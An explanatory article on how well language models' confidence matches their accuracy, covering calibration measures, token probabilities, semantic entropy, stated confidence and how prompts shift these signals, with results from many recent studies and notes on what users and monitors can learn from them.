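# Showing calibrated uncertainty in language model outputs to users and monitors

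## What does it mean for a language model's confidence to be calibrated?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Chat assistants and coding agents write by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities, and most products return the text without the probabilities. A sentence stating a drug dose or a court ruling can therefore look the same whether the model gave the key word a probability of 0.99 or 0.40.

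A language model's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration was a concern before language models existed, and meteorologists have scored probability forecasts since at least 1950, when Glenn Brier published the measure now named after him. It has become pressing for language models because people act on their answers, and software increasingly does so without anyone reading them first.

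### From a context to a word

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, take the opening words "So long and thanks for" and pretend that the vocabulary has only four words. The network gives each candidate a raw score, or logit: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function turns these scores, written z, into positive numbers that sum to one:

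$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At a temperature T of 1, the four probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A lower temperature sharpens the distribution, so at 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59. A higher temperature flattens it, and at 10 the four probabilities are nearly equal.

A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks one token. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token. Sampling, the more common method, draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "all" comes out about 44 times in 100 and "the" about 33 times. The decoder appends the chosen token to the context, and the network runs again on the longer text. With either method, the text doesn't record the other three words, so a reader who sees "all" cannot tell whether its probability was 0.44 or 0.99.

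In an agent, a program that lets the model take actions, random sampling can change what the agent does as well as how it words its output. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a toy customer-support agent whose next token can be to look up the order (probability 0.637), escalate the case (0.202), ask for clarification (0.142) or deny the request (0.019). Under plain sampling, about one run in fifty opens with a denial. The action changes what the agent observes next, and that observation enters the context that later steps build on. In a log of the text alone, this denial would look the same as one the model had given a probability of 0.99.

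The 0.33 on "the" means only that the sentence could continue in another way, not that the model doubts any fact. A token probability comes close to a confidence in an answer when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option.

### Three outputs and two audiences

*GLiDE* (2026), which presents a model for fast automated decisions, uses that arrangement. In one example, a parcel has arrived damaged, the customer has attached two photos, and the model is asked what the support agent should do. Each option has a one-letter code, and the prompt ends where the letter should come next. The desired output is a probability for each option: refund 0.64, replace 0.21, escalate 0.11, and ask for more information 0.04.

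The model could express the same judgement in two other forms. It could write "Refund the customer; I am about 65% sure". This is a stated confidence, a number or phrase that the model samples as text, like the rest of its answer. Or it could write only "Refund the customer". Plain text may include a hedge but doesn't have to, and here the reader no longer sees the 0.21 assigned to a replacement.

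A few products no longer output text. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, announced a commercial model that returns only probabilities for options the caller supplies, and wrote that it "can't hallucinate". This is true in the narrow sense that the model cannot write anything outside the list, but it can still assign 0.97 to the wrong option. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) audit this model and an open-weight rival, and ask what a caller may conclude from an output like "billing, 0.97". The same question applies to a percentage that a chatbot writes.

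Calibration matters both to users, who decide whether to rely on an output, and to monitors, the people or programs that check a model's outputs, reasoning or internal signals for errors and misconduct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that users and downstream software see only the generated text, so they rely on its stated confidence and hedging. A monitor with access to the model's probabilities can use those too. Users and monitors also tend to want different things from a confidence figure, and the standard measures show the difference.

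### Measuring confidence against results

Every one of these measures needs two inputs per answer: a confidence between 0 and 1, and a verdict on whether the answer was right. Perfect calibration means that, for every confidence level c,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

Calibration is a property of groups of answers. Brom and Weigang stress that it concerns how often answers with confidence c are right and doesn't tell us whether any single one of them is right.

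The most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts N answers into M bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin B by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. The model is calibrated in bins that fall on the diagonal and overconfident in bins that fall below it.

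ECE depends on where the bin edges fall. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 0.9 confidence and 50 with 0.7, and 80% of each group are right. ECE is 0.1 if the two groups fall in separate bins but zero if they share one, because the overconfidence in the first group cancels the underconfidence in the second. Brom and Weigang note that the estimate also tends to be too high when there are few answers per bin.

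The Brier score avoids bins. With p for the confidence in an answer, and y equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, it is the mean squared error:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

It is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that misreporting never pays. If an answer's true chance of being right is q, then reporting p brings an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and only p = q makes the first term vanish. (Studies of multiple-choice questions often sum the squared error over all the options, so their Brier scores run higher than those computed with this formula.)

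The third measure, AUROC, ignores the size of the numbers and looks at their order. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The ability that AUROC measures is discrimination.

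### A hundred answers

For example, a model might give 100 answers. It assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 60 of them, and 45 of those are right. It assigns 0.6 to the other 40, and 24 of those are right.

The first group's accuracy is 0.75, which is 0.15 below its confidence, and the second group's accuracy matches its confidence, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The squared errors add up to 45 × 0.1² + 15 × 0.9² + 24 × 0.4² + 16 × 0.6² = 22.2, which gives a Brier score of 0.222 when averaged over the 100 answers. AUROC compares each of the 69 right answers with each of the 31 wrong ones. Of these 2,139 pairs, the right answer has the higher confidence in 720, the lower in 360, and the same in 1,059. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is about 0.58, so confidence weakly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

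We can correct the overconfidence either by giving every answer a confidence of 0.69, the overall accuracy, or by lowering the 0.9 confidences to 0.75 and leaving the 0.6 ones unchanged.

| Confidence on the answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on sixty, 0.6 on forty | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| 0.69 on all hundred | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 on sixty, 0.6 on forty | 0 | 0.2085 | 0.58 |

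Both repairs give a perfect ECE, but a uniform confidence of 0.69 doesn't distinguish answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely. The relabelling has the better Brier score, where lower is better, and the components of the score show why. An overall accuracy of 69% sets a baseline of 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139. Sorting the answers into a better and a worse group lowers the score by 0.0054, and the overconfidence in the first group raises it by 0.0135. The relabelling keeps the sorting and removes the overconfidence, so it scores 0.2085. The uniform 0.69 scores 0.2139, which is still better than the 0.2220 for the original figures, because their overconfidence raises the score more than their sorting lowers it.

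The value of each repair depends on who uses the confidence scores. A reviewer with time to check forty answers would choose the forty marked 0.6 and find 16 of the 31 errors. If every answer were marked 0.69, the reviewer would have to choose at random and could expect to find about 12. Relabelling 0.9 as 0.75 doesn't help this reviewer, because the order of the answers stays the same. It is much more useful to someone with a single answer marked 0.9, who would otherwise assume a 10% chance of error when the actual rate is 25%.

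Calibration and discrimination are different properties, and arguments for one sometimes rely on the benefits of the other. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue for calibration by comparing two models that are each right 90% of the time, one of which has confidence scores that flag its errors. But a model with the same accuracy that gave every answer a confidence of 0.9 would be perfectly calibrated and would flag no errors. They acknowledge this with a similar example, yet call AUROC less useful for deployment. That seems fair for a user reading a single score, but mistaken for a monitor who must choose which outputs to inspect.

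### The same gap in real models

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on a hard multiple-choice benchmark and compared their rankings by ECE and AUROC. The correlation was generally low, and close to zero when the confidence came from hedging words such as "probably", which a second model converted into a score. The near-zero correlation may be partly an artefact. Small models often ignored the required format, and the scoring model tended to rate such replies as very uncertain. Many of these replies were wrong, so the small models' AUROC rose for reasons that had little to do with hedging. The generally low correlation fits the arithmetic above, and is also why *Truth in Contrast* (2026), a study of factual judgements drawn from model probabilities, interprets ECE only alongside the Brier score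 and AUROC.

Raw probabilities can be much further off than in the worked example. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a model from the Qwen family had more than 0.99 confidence in its answers to 68.9% of the English questions, but only 65.6% of those answers were right. If those questions formed their own bin, they would add at least 0.23 to the ECE. Dividing the logits by a single temperature fitted for each language (8.7 for English and 10.9 for Arabic) removed most of the calibration error. The paper rightly warns that the low remaining error does not show that the confidence scores are useful. Applying one temperature to every question adds no information about which answers are wrong.

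A model can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on some tasks. *Zuse* (2026), which describes a decision model for European languages, reports a low calibration error over its whole test suite, but the error ranges from 0.007 on the best source of questions to 0.091 on a Norwegian quiz. It varied more with the type of task than with the language. A calibration figure from one set of questions is therefore weak evidence about another, and a developer who moves a model to a new task needs to measure its calibration again.

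The calibration of stated confidence also depends on how hard the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models for a numerical confidence in their answers to six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long known in people.

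### Missing knowledge and open questions

A model's confidence can be low for two different reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. For example, the model may not have reliably learned when a minor treaty was signed, and more training data or access to the right document would resolve the uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself. "When did the war end?" has several good answers until someone specifies which war, and more training would not resolve that ambiguity.

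Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, in which the second kind dominates. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within a set number of years of the truth. Official US life tables supply the real probability. Even the best possible guesses would succeed only 56.8% of the time on average, so a good model has to report uncertainty that it cannot reduce. With a margin of one year, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, while the real figure was 9.6%. With a margin of twenty years, they gave 80.5%, while the real figure was 92.0%.

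ECE, the Brier score and AUROC do not distinguish uncertainty caused by missing knowledge from uncertainty caused by ambiguous input. A confidence of 0.6 is calibrated if 60% of the answers given that confidence are right, regardless of why the other 40% are wrong. But the user's best next step depends on the cause, which a single percentage does not identify. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend retrieval or further training where knowledge is missing, and abstention where the input is ambiguous. For many ambiguous requests, a clarifying question would be more useful than abstaining.

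### Calibrated to what?

The calibration described so far compares a model's confidence with the truth. Some researchers instead measure faithful calibration, which is how closely the confidence a model expresses matches the confidence shown by its internal signals or repeated samples. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia a hundred times, answers "Sydney" 95 times, and states 95% confidence in that answer. The stated confidence is faithful because it matches the model's own behaviour, even though the answer is wrong. If the samples were split evenly between Sydney and Canberra and the model wrote "certainly Canberra", the answer would be right but the stated confidence would be unfaithful.

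Training can also produce confidence that meets one standard but not the other. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a factual multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. On questions close to the training data, the trained confidence followed actual accuracy. In other domains it followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model's answers concentrated on one option. Consistency tracking appeared early in training and carried over to new datasets, while accuracy tracking appeared later and was limited to questions close to the training data. On unfamiliar questions, such training may therefore give the highest confidence to the errors a model makes most consistently.

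Calibration to the truth is what matters to users. Monitors can use both kinds of calibration, because a gap between the confidence a model states and the confidence its samples imply is evidence that the stated confidence doesn't reflect the model's own state, even when the answer is correct.

### What developers report

Developers publish little about their models' calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public technical reports and model cards of recent releases from nine model families for their 2026 paper: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. These documents include results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks for every family, but no calibration results. They name one earlier exception, OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which documented how training on human preferences affected the model's calibration.

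The review is meant as an illustration, not a complete survey, and may have missed isolated cases. Its list also mixes 2026 releases with older ones such as Llama 3. Still, oversight can't easily explain nine out of nine, and neither can the effort required. For multiple-choice, short-answer, mathematics and coding benchmarks, the developer already knows whether each answer is correct and only needs to record a confidence next to it. Calibration is harder to measure for open-ended writing, which is a large part of what people ask of chat assistants. When many different replies would be acceptable, there is no single target whose probability one could look up, and often no clear line between right and wrong.

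## What do token probabilities reveal about an answer?

Even a short factual answer usually takes several tokens, and the model computes a probability for each token but not for the answer as a whole. A token score combines these probabilities into a single measure of confidence in the answer. There are several ways to compute this score, and they can give very different results for the same words.

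### From tokens to a score

The most direct method multiplies the token probabilities. For a prompt x and an answer y of n tokens,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it, gives the exact chance that the model, sampling at a temperature of 1, writes those words in that order. The drawback is that this product shrinks as answers get longer. A sentence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a probability of only 0.36, compared with 0.95 for a one-token answer.

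The usual correction is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, also called the length-normalised probability:

$$\bar{P}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

The twenty-token sentence now scores 0.95. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues use this correction in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) but concede that it has little theoretical justification. It can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a ten-token sentence gives the date of a treaty, with nine tokens at 0.99 and the token for the year at 0.40. The product is 0.37, close to the probability of the year. The geometric mean is 0.90, because the nine high-probability tokens outweigh the uncertain one.

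This dilution may have affected a comparison by Tao and colleagues, who found across 80 models that hedging words gave better calibration and discrimination than token probabilities. Their prompt asked for brief reasoning as well as an answer, and they averaged token probabilities over the whole response, so many of the tokens in the average were not part of the answer.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the length problem, because the answer is a single letter. The model may still put some probability on tokens that are not options, such as "The" at the start of a sentence. Dividing each option's probability by the total for all the options removes this leakage:

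$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}$$

If A has 0.48, B 0.12, C 0.06 and D 0.04, the letters add up to 0.70, and A's renormalised probability is 0.69.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used these letter probabilities to provide some of the first evidence that large language models could be well calibrated. It tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The largest were well calibrated, provided that the prompt listed the options before asking for a letter. Without the list, a model would split probability between equivalent answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

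The calibration did not extend to judging each option separately. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell sharply. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and putting twenty example questions in the prompt did not help. Renormalised letter probabilities compare the listed options with one another, and they add up to one even if every option is wrong.

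### The probability of "True"

Kadavath and colleagues had the model judge a single answer by turning that answer into a multiple-choice question. The model first answers freely. A second prompt then repeats the question, gives the proposed answer and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model assigns to (A) is called P(True). It is still a token probability, but it concerns the claim instead of the wording, which is much closer to what a reader wants to know.

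Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed near 50% for typical answers. With twenty examples, it became reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 0.5 were right far more often than the rest. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking it to assess one of them improved results more on short factual questions than on code and mathematical word problems. Models were also worse at assessing their own answers than at assessing those of smaller models.

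P(True) still does well on newer models, but it is sensitive to how the instruction is worded. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, compared five confidence methods on nine models, and P(True) had the highest AUROC. They then rephrased the instruction in ten equivalent ways. For one answer from GPT-4o, P(True) ranged from 0.38 to 1.00 across these versions, while the length-normalised probability ranged from 0.80 to 1.00.

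### One answer in several wordings

Suppose that a model is asked who won the US presidential election of 1960, and that it would write one of four strings:

| String | Probability | Meaning | Total for the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFK | 0.35 | Kennedy won | 0.80 |
| John F. Kennedy | 0.30 | Kennedy won | |
| Kennedy | 0.15 | Kennedy won | |
| Nixon | 0.20 | Nixon won | 0.20 |

Three of the strings make the same claim, and their probabilities add up to 0.80. The most probable string has only 0.35, but most of the apparent doubt is about how to write Kennedy's name.

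Entropy puts a number on the difference. It measures how widely a distribution spreads, and it is zero when one outcome has all the probability:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy over the four strings is 1.34 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural), close to the maximum of 1.39 for four outcomes. The entropy over the two meanings is 0.50 nats, less than the 0.69 of a fair coin toss.

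Xia and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-4o. For a question whose correct answer was "Ovary", the model's length-normalised probability for that answer ranged from 0.44 to 0.80 depending on how the answer was written. A wrong answer, naming the Fallopian tube, got 0.75, so whether it ranked above the correct answer depended on how the correct answer was written.

The 0.80 from adding up the wordings is the chance that this model, given this prompt, will answer "Kennedy" in some form, not the probability that Kennedy won. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that such a figure compares a response with the other responses the model might give, not with the facts. The model can give a high probability to a misconception that is common in the training text.

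### Semantic entropy

The entropy over meanings is called semantic entropy, and Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it as a way to estimate uncertainty in free text. With c for a set of strings that share a meaning,

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} P(y \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

No one can list every string a model might write, so the method works from a sample. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1. They used GPT-3.5 to check which answers implied each other, given the question, and grouped those together. They added up the probabilities within each group and rescaled the totals to get the distribution over meanings.

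"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" examines confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might give the right variant of a protein on one run and a wrong variant on the next. The paper evaluates semantic entropy, a measure of how much sampled answers vary in meaning, on six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and five question sets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, search queries and arithmetic. Averaged over the thirty combinations, semantic entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states.

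A variant that ignores the probabilities and counts how many samples fall into each group did about as well, so the method can also be used with products that return only text. Farquhar and colleagues tested this variant on biographies written by GPT-4. They split each biography into claims and generated questions that each claim would answer. The variant again predicted false claims better than asking the model directly.

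Grouping sampled answers by meaning can go wrong. In one example, some samples dated the launch of a broadcaster's digital service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. Whether two answers mean the same thing depends on what the user needs, and here the exact day probably didn't matter.

Later tests have been less favourable to semantic entropy. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that the probability of the single most likely answer is also a principled measure of uncertainty. They approximate it by generating one answer greedily and multiplying its token probabilities, without normalising for length. In their experiments this matched or beat semantic entropy with a fraction of the computation. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports a similar result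 for five newer models. It scores methods on how well they pick out wrong answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On questions with a single right answer, the product of token probabilities scored 0.580 and semantic entropy 0.589.

This is surprising if wording accounts for as much of the spread as it does in the Kennedy example. It may be because the questions call for short answers, which leave less room for paraphrase.

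Which method wins also depends on how researchers decide which answers are right. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) counted how often each method finished in the top three. When correctness was averaged over several language models acting as judges, length-normalised semantic entropy did so in 56% of tests and the greedy answer's probability in 38%. Under the rule that most favoured each method, the figures were 67% and 69%. All three researchers who proposed the greedy-answer method worked on this paper, so its less favourable result for that method is fairly credible. Even the length of the answer, a crude stand-in for uncertainty, rose from 31% to 56% under a favourable rule. A lead of 0.01 or 0.02 therefore means little, although the gap of about 0.1 in the original study is harder to dismiss.

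### The same answer after a different prompt

A token's probability depends on all the text before it, including the instructions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured the effect of the instructions by changing nothing else.

Kim and Kang tested five open instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on four sets of short-answer questions. Each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset had between 734 and 1,155 questions. The prompt asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the verdict on whether the answer was right fixed. They fed the same answer back to the model after different texts and recorded the geometric mean of its token probabilities each time.

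| Text before the frozen answer | Mean token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question, with "Answer:" moved into the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The original prompt, asking for a guess and a probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

After the bare question, the token score was barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. After the original prompt it was fairly good, and it improved in all 20 combinations. Stated confidence was held fixed, so its AUROC was 0.702 with either prompt. A researcher who reads the token probabilities after the bare question would conclude that stated confidence is the better signal, and one who uses the original prompt would usually conclude the opposite. The better signal changed with the prompt in 8 of the 20 combinations, with confidence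 intervals that supported both conclusions. In 5 others the averages reversed, but the intervals were too wide to be sure.

Calibration also changed with the prompt, although the token score's mean ECE was almost the same after the bare question (0.309) as after the original prompt (0.308). The scores were too low in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the original prompt. Which prompt gave better calibration depended largely on how often the model was right. For calibration as well, the better of the two signals switched in 8 combinations.

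Most of the improvement in AUROC came from the instruction to give a short guess, and moving "Answer:" had little effect. Asking for a probability raised the mean token score from 0.663 to 0.732 but left the AUROC almost unchanged (0.759 without the request, 0.757 with it). Kim and Kang caution that the size of each effect depends on the order of the changes, so they do not attribute the shift to any single part of the prompt.

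The Kennedy example suggests a reason. After a bare question, an assistant might reply with a name, a full sentence or a paragraph, and the probability of one short string mostly reflects this choice of form. An instruction to give only a short guess rules out most other forms, so more of the remaining spread reflects uncertainty about which answer is right. The multiple-choice results are consistent with this: when the same models answered with a letter, the AUROC changed by only 0.043 on average, and which signal was better never changed.

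Selection also raises an answer's score. Greedy decoding picks tokens because they are probable after a particular prompt, so the answer tends to score well after that prompt. Kim and Kang compared the frozen answers with answers the same models gave to a simpler instruction. The frozen answers scored 0.187 higher than the others after the prompt that had produced the frozen answers, but almost the same after the bare question.

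The shift was at least as large in four bigger models with up to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker and less consistent in base models, which have had no assistant training. The experiment covered short English answers from open models that did not reason first. Closed models may behave differently.

Stated confidence has a similar weakness when someone else supplies the answer. On trivia questions, the models' stated confidence was 0.114 higher for the dataset's main form of a correct answer than for an accepted alternative. Across all four datasets, it was only 0.056 higher for the right answer than for another model's plausible wrong answer.

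A developer's threshold for token scores is valid only for the prompt it was set on. A system that rejected every answer with a token score below 0.5 would reject most answers after the bare question and far fewer after the original prompt. Recalibration doesn't solve this problem. In all 20 of Kim and Kang's combinations, a correction fitted on one prompt and applied to the other gave a worse Brier score than a correction fitted on the same prompt it was applied to.

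Anyone who publishes token scores must disclose the prompt and decoding method that produced the answer. They must also disclose the full text that preceded the answer when they read the probabilities, including the hidden formatting that a chat model adds around each message. Finally, they need to state how they combined the token probabilities and how they judged whether answers were right. Kim and Kang recommend reporting AUROC alongside ECE, stating how ECE was estimated, and calling one signal better only when the confidence intervals support it.

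The score must also be for the model's own answer. After the original prompt, replacing that answer with the dataset's reference answer lowered the mean token score from 0.732 to 0.273. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 methods from 12 earlier studies that compared token-based or sampling-based confidence with stated confidence. For four of the methods, readers had to infer which prompt produced the score. The selection was targeted, so it doesn't show how common this omission is.

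### What the distribution adds to the text

In the Kennedy example, about one reader in five would see only the answer "Nixon". If shown the distribution over meanings, that reader would see that the model gave Kennedy four times the probability of Nixon, and would know which alternative to check.

The distribution also distinguishes a near-tie from general doubt. Suppose a support agent's preferred action has a probability of 0.45. If the second action has 0.43, the two are almost equally likely, and a reviewer can compare them. If eleven other actions have 0.05 each, the model has a clear favourite but no strong alternative. A confidence score based only on the top probability would be the same in both cases. The full distribution matters to monitors as well as users, and an auditor may also care about harmful actions with very small probabilities, which seldom appear in sampled text.

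However, near-ties between strings can be misleading. "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" are only 0.05 apart in probability, but they make the same claim. The gap between the two meanings is 0.60.

Token scores also tend to rank answers more finely than stated confidence does. Kim and Kang had models rate a correct answer and another model's wrong answer to the same question, and in 46% of the pairs the models stated the same confidence for both.

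### Confident errors and unexplained doubt

When a model gives a wrong answer a high probability, every measure based on the spread of its answers will miss the error. Semantic entropy, for example, is zero if all the samples repeat the same mistake. A pilot study in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that in many of the errors semantic entropy missed, the model gave nearly identical wrong answers from one run to the next. Farquhar and colleagues excluded consistent errors from what their method is meant to detect.

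In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found that some such errors do not come from false beliefs the model learned in training. They selected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then put each question in a slightly different setting. In one setting, a child asked for help with a school project. In the other, the prompt described two students preparing for a test and contained a few spelling mistakes. The model then answered some of the questions incorrectly.

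Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by its lead over the second most probable token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still fell on the confident side of the threshold. In one comparison, about a fifth of a base model's errors had a probability above 0.5, while about a fifth of its instruction-tuned version's errors had one above 0.9. The confident errors overlapped between the two settings much more than chance would predict.

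For a monitor, a high token probability is weak evidence that an answer is right, even on questions the model can answer. Asking the same question in another setting may reveal an error that the original probabilities did not.

Like a single percentage, the distribution doesn't show why a model is in doubt. *Why Don't You Know?* tested this with 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one had several, and one was too vague to answer without clarification. A model that knows all N equally good answers to a question may give each a probability of 1/N. For example, if asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, it could split its probability evenly between them and appear to be guessing. Semantic entropy doesn't help here because the two answers have different meanings. On questions with several right answers, the score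 fell from 0.580 to 0.417 for the plain product and from 0.589 to 0.429 for semantic entropy.

Vague questions had the opposite effect. The models almost never responded with a clarifying question. They consistently answered one interpretation, so their measured uncertainty was lower than for questions they got wrong. A user would see high confidence even if that interpretation wasn't the one they intended.

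When the test mixed vague questions with clear ones, stated confidence did slightly worse on average than the plain product. But it was the best of the 16 methods tested for two of the five models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-14B. Some models' stated confidence can apparently reflect that a question is unclear, even when their token probabilities show little doubt about the answer.

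## How much uncertainty can be recovered from text alone?

Someone who receives only a model's text can estimate its uncertainty by asking the model how sure it is, or by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. Both methods work with any model that returns text. Asking for a stated confidence adds a few extra tokens, while generating ten answers uses about ten times as many tokens as generating one.

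### Asking for a number

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans showed that GPT-3 could learn to write a confidence next to its answers without using token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues skipped the special training and prompted chat assistants for a probability. According to Grimbly's *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), they found that closed models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities on short English questions. Results for an open model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, were mixed.

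In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared many ways of prompting for confidence and combining repeated answers. Stated confidence was often too high, although more capable models tended to be better calibrated.

That improvement has been uneven. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some required careful arithmetic or picturing a physical scene. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for a fact unavailable to any model, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A model that guessed among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated confidences were either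 close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both had a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, and Gemini was the most accurate model in the test. Claude matched Gemini's score with fewer right answers, so its confidence figures were more informative.

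Stated confidence can also be far too high on the hardest tasks and still be useful for ranking. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They removed problems that were already solved or had no clear true-or-false form. On the remaining 87, the model's average probability was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but it settled only nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

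The AUROC, however, was 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 0.75, or 23.5%, compared with five of the other 70. Its figures would have saved a mathematician time in deciding where to start, but would have badly misled anyone who took them literally. With only nine successes, the AUROC is a rough estimate. The design also makes overconfidence more likely, because a model that picks the problems it rates most solvable will tend to pick those it has overrated. The model was also forecasting future work, which is harder than judging an answer already written.

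### Favourite numbers

When models state their confidence as a number, they use very little of the scale. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-32B labelled 872 film reviews as positive or negative and gave its confidence in each label from 0 to 100. The model used only eight different values, and it stated exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews.

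This limits how the figures can be used. Suppose a company wants to accept the model's confident labels and send the rest to a person. If it sends the least confident 23.6%, the remaining labels are 97.9% accurate. If it wants 98%, it has to send 39.7%, because the model uses no confidence value that would allow a threshold in between.

Larger models also concentrate their stated confidence on a few values. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on general knowledge, mathematical word problems and common misconceptions. The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available confidence values, and each model's three most common values covered at least 78% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% confidence on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95%, and was right on 85% of those questions.

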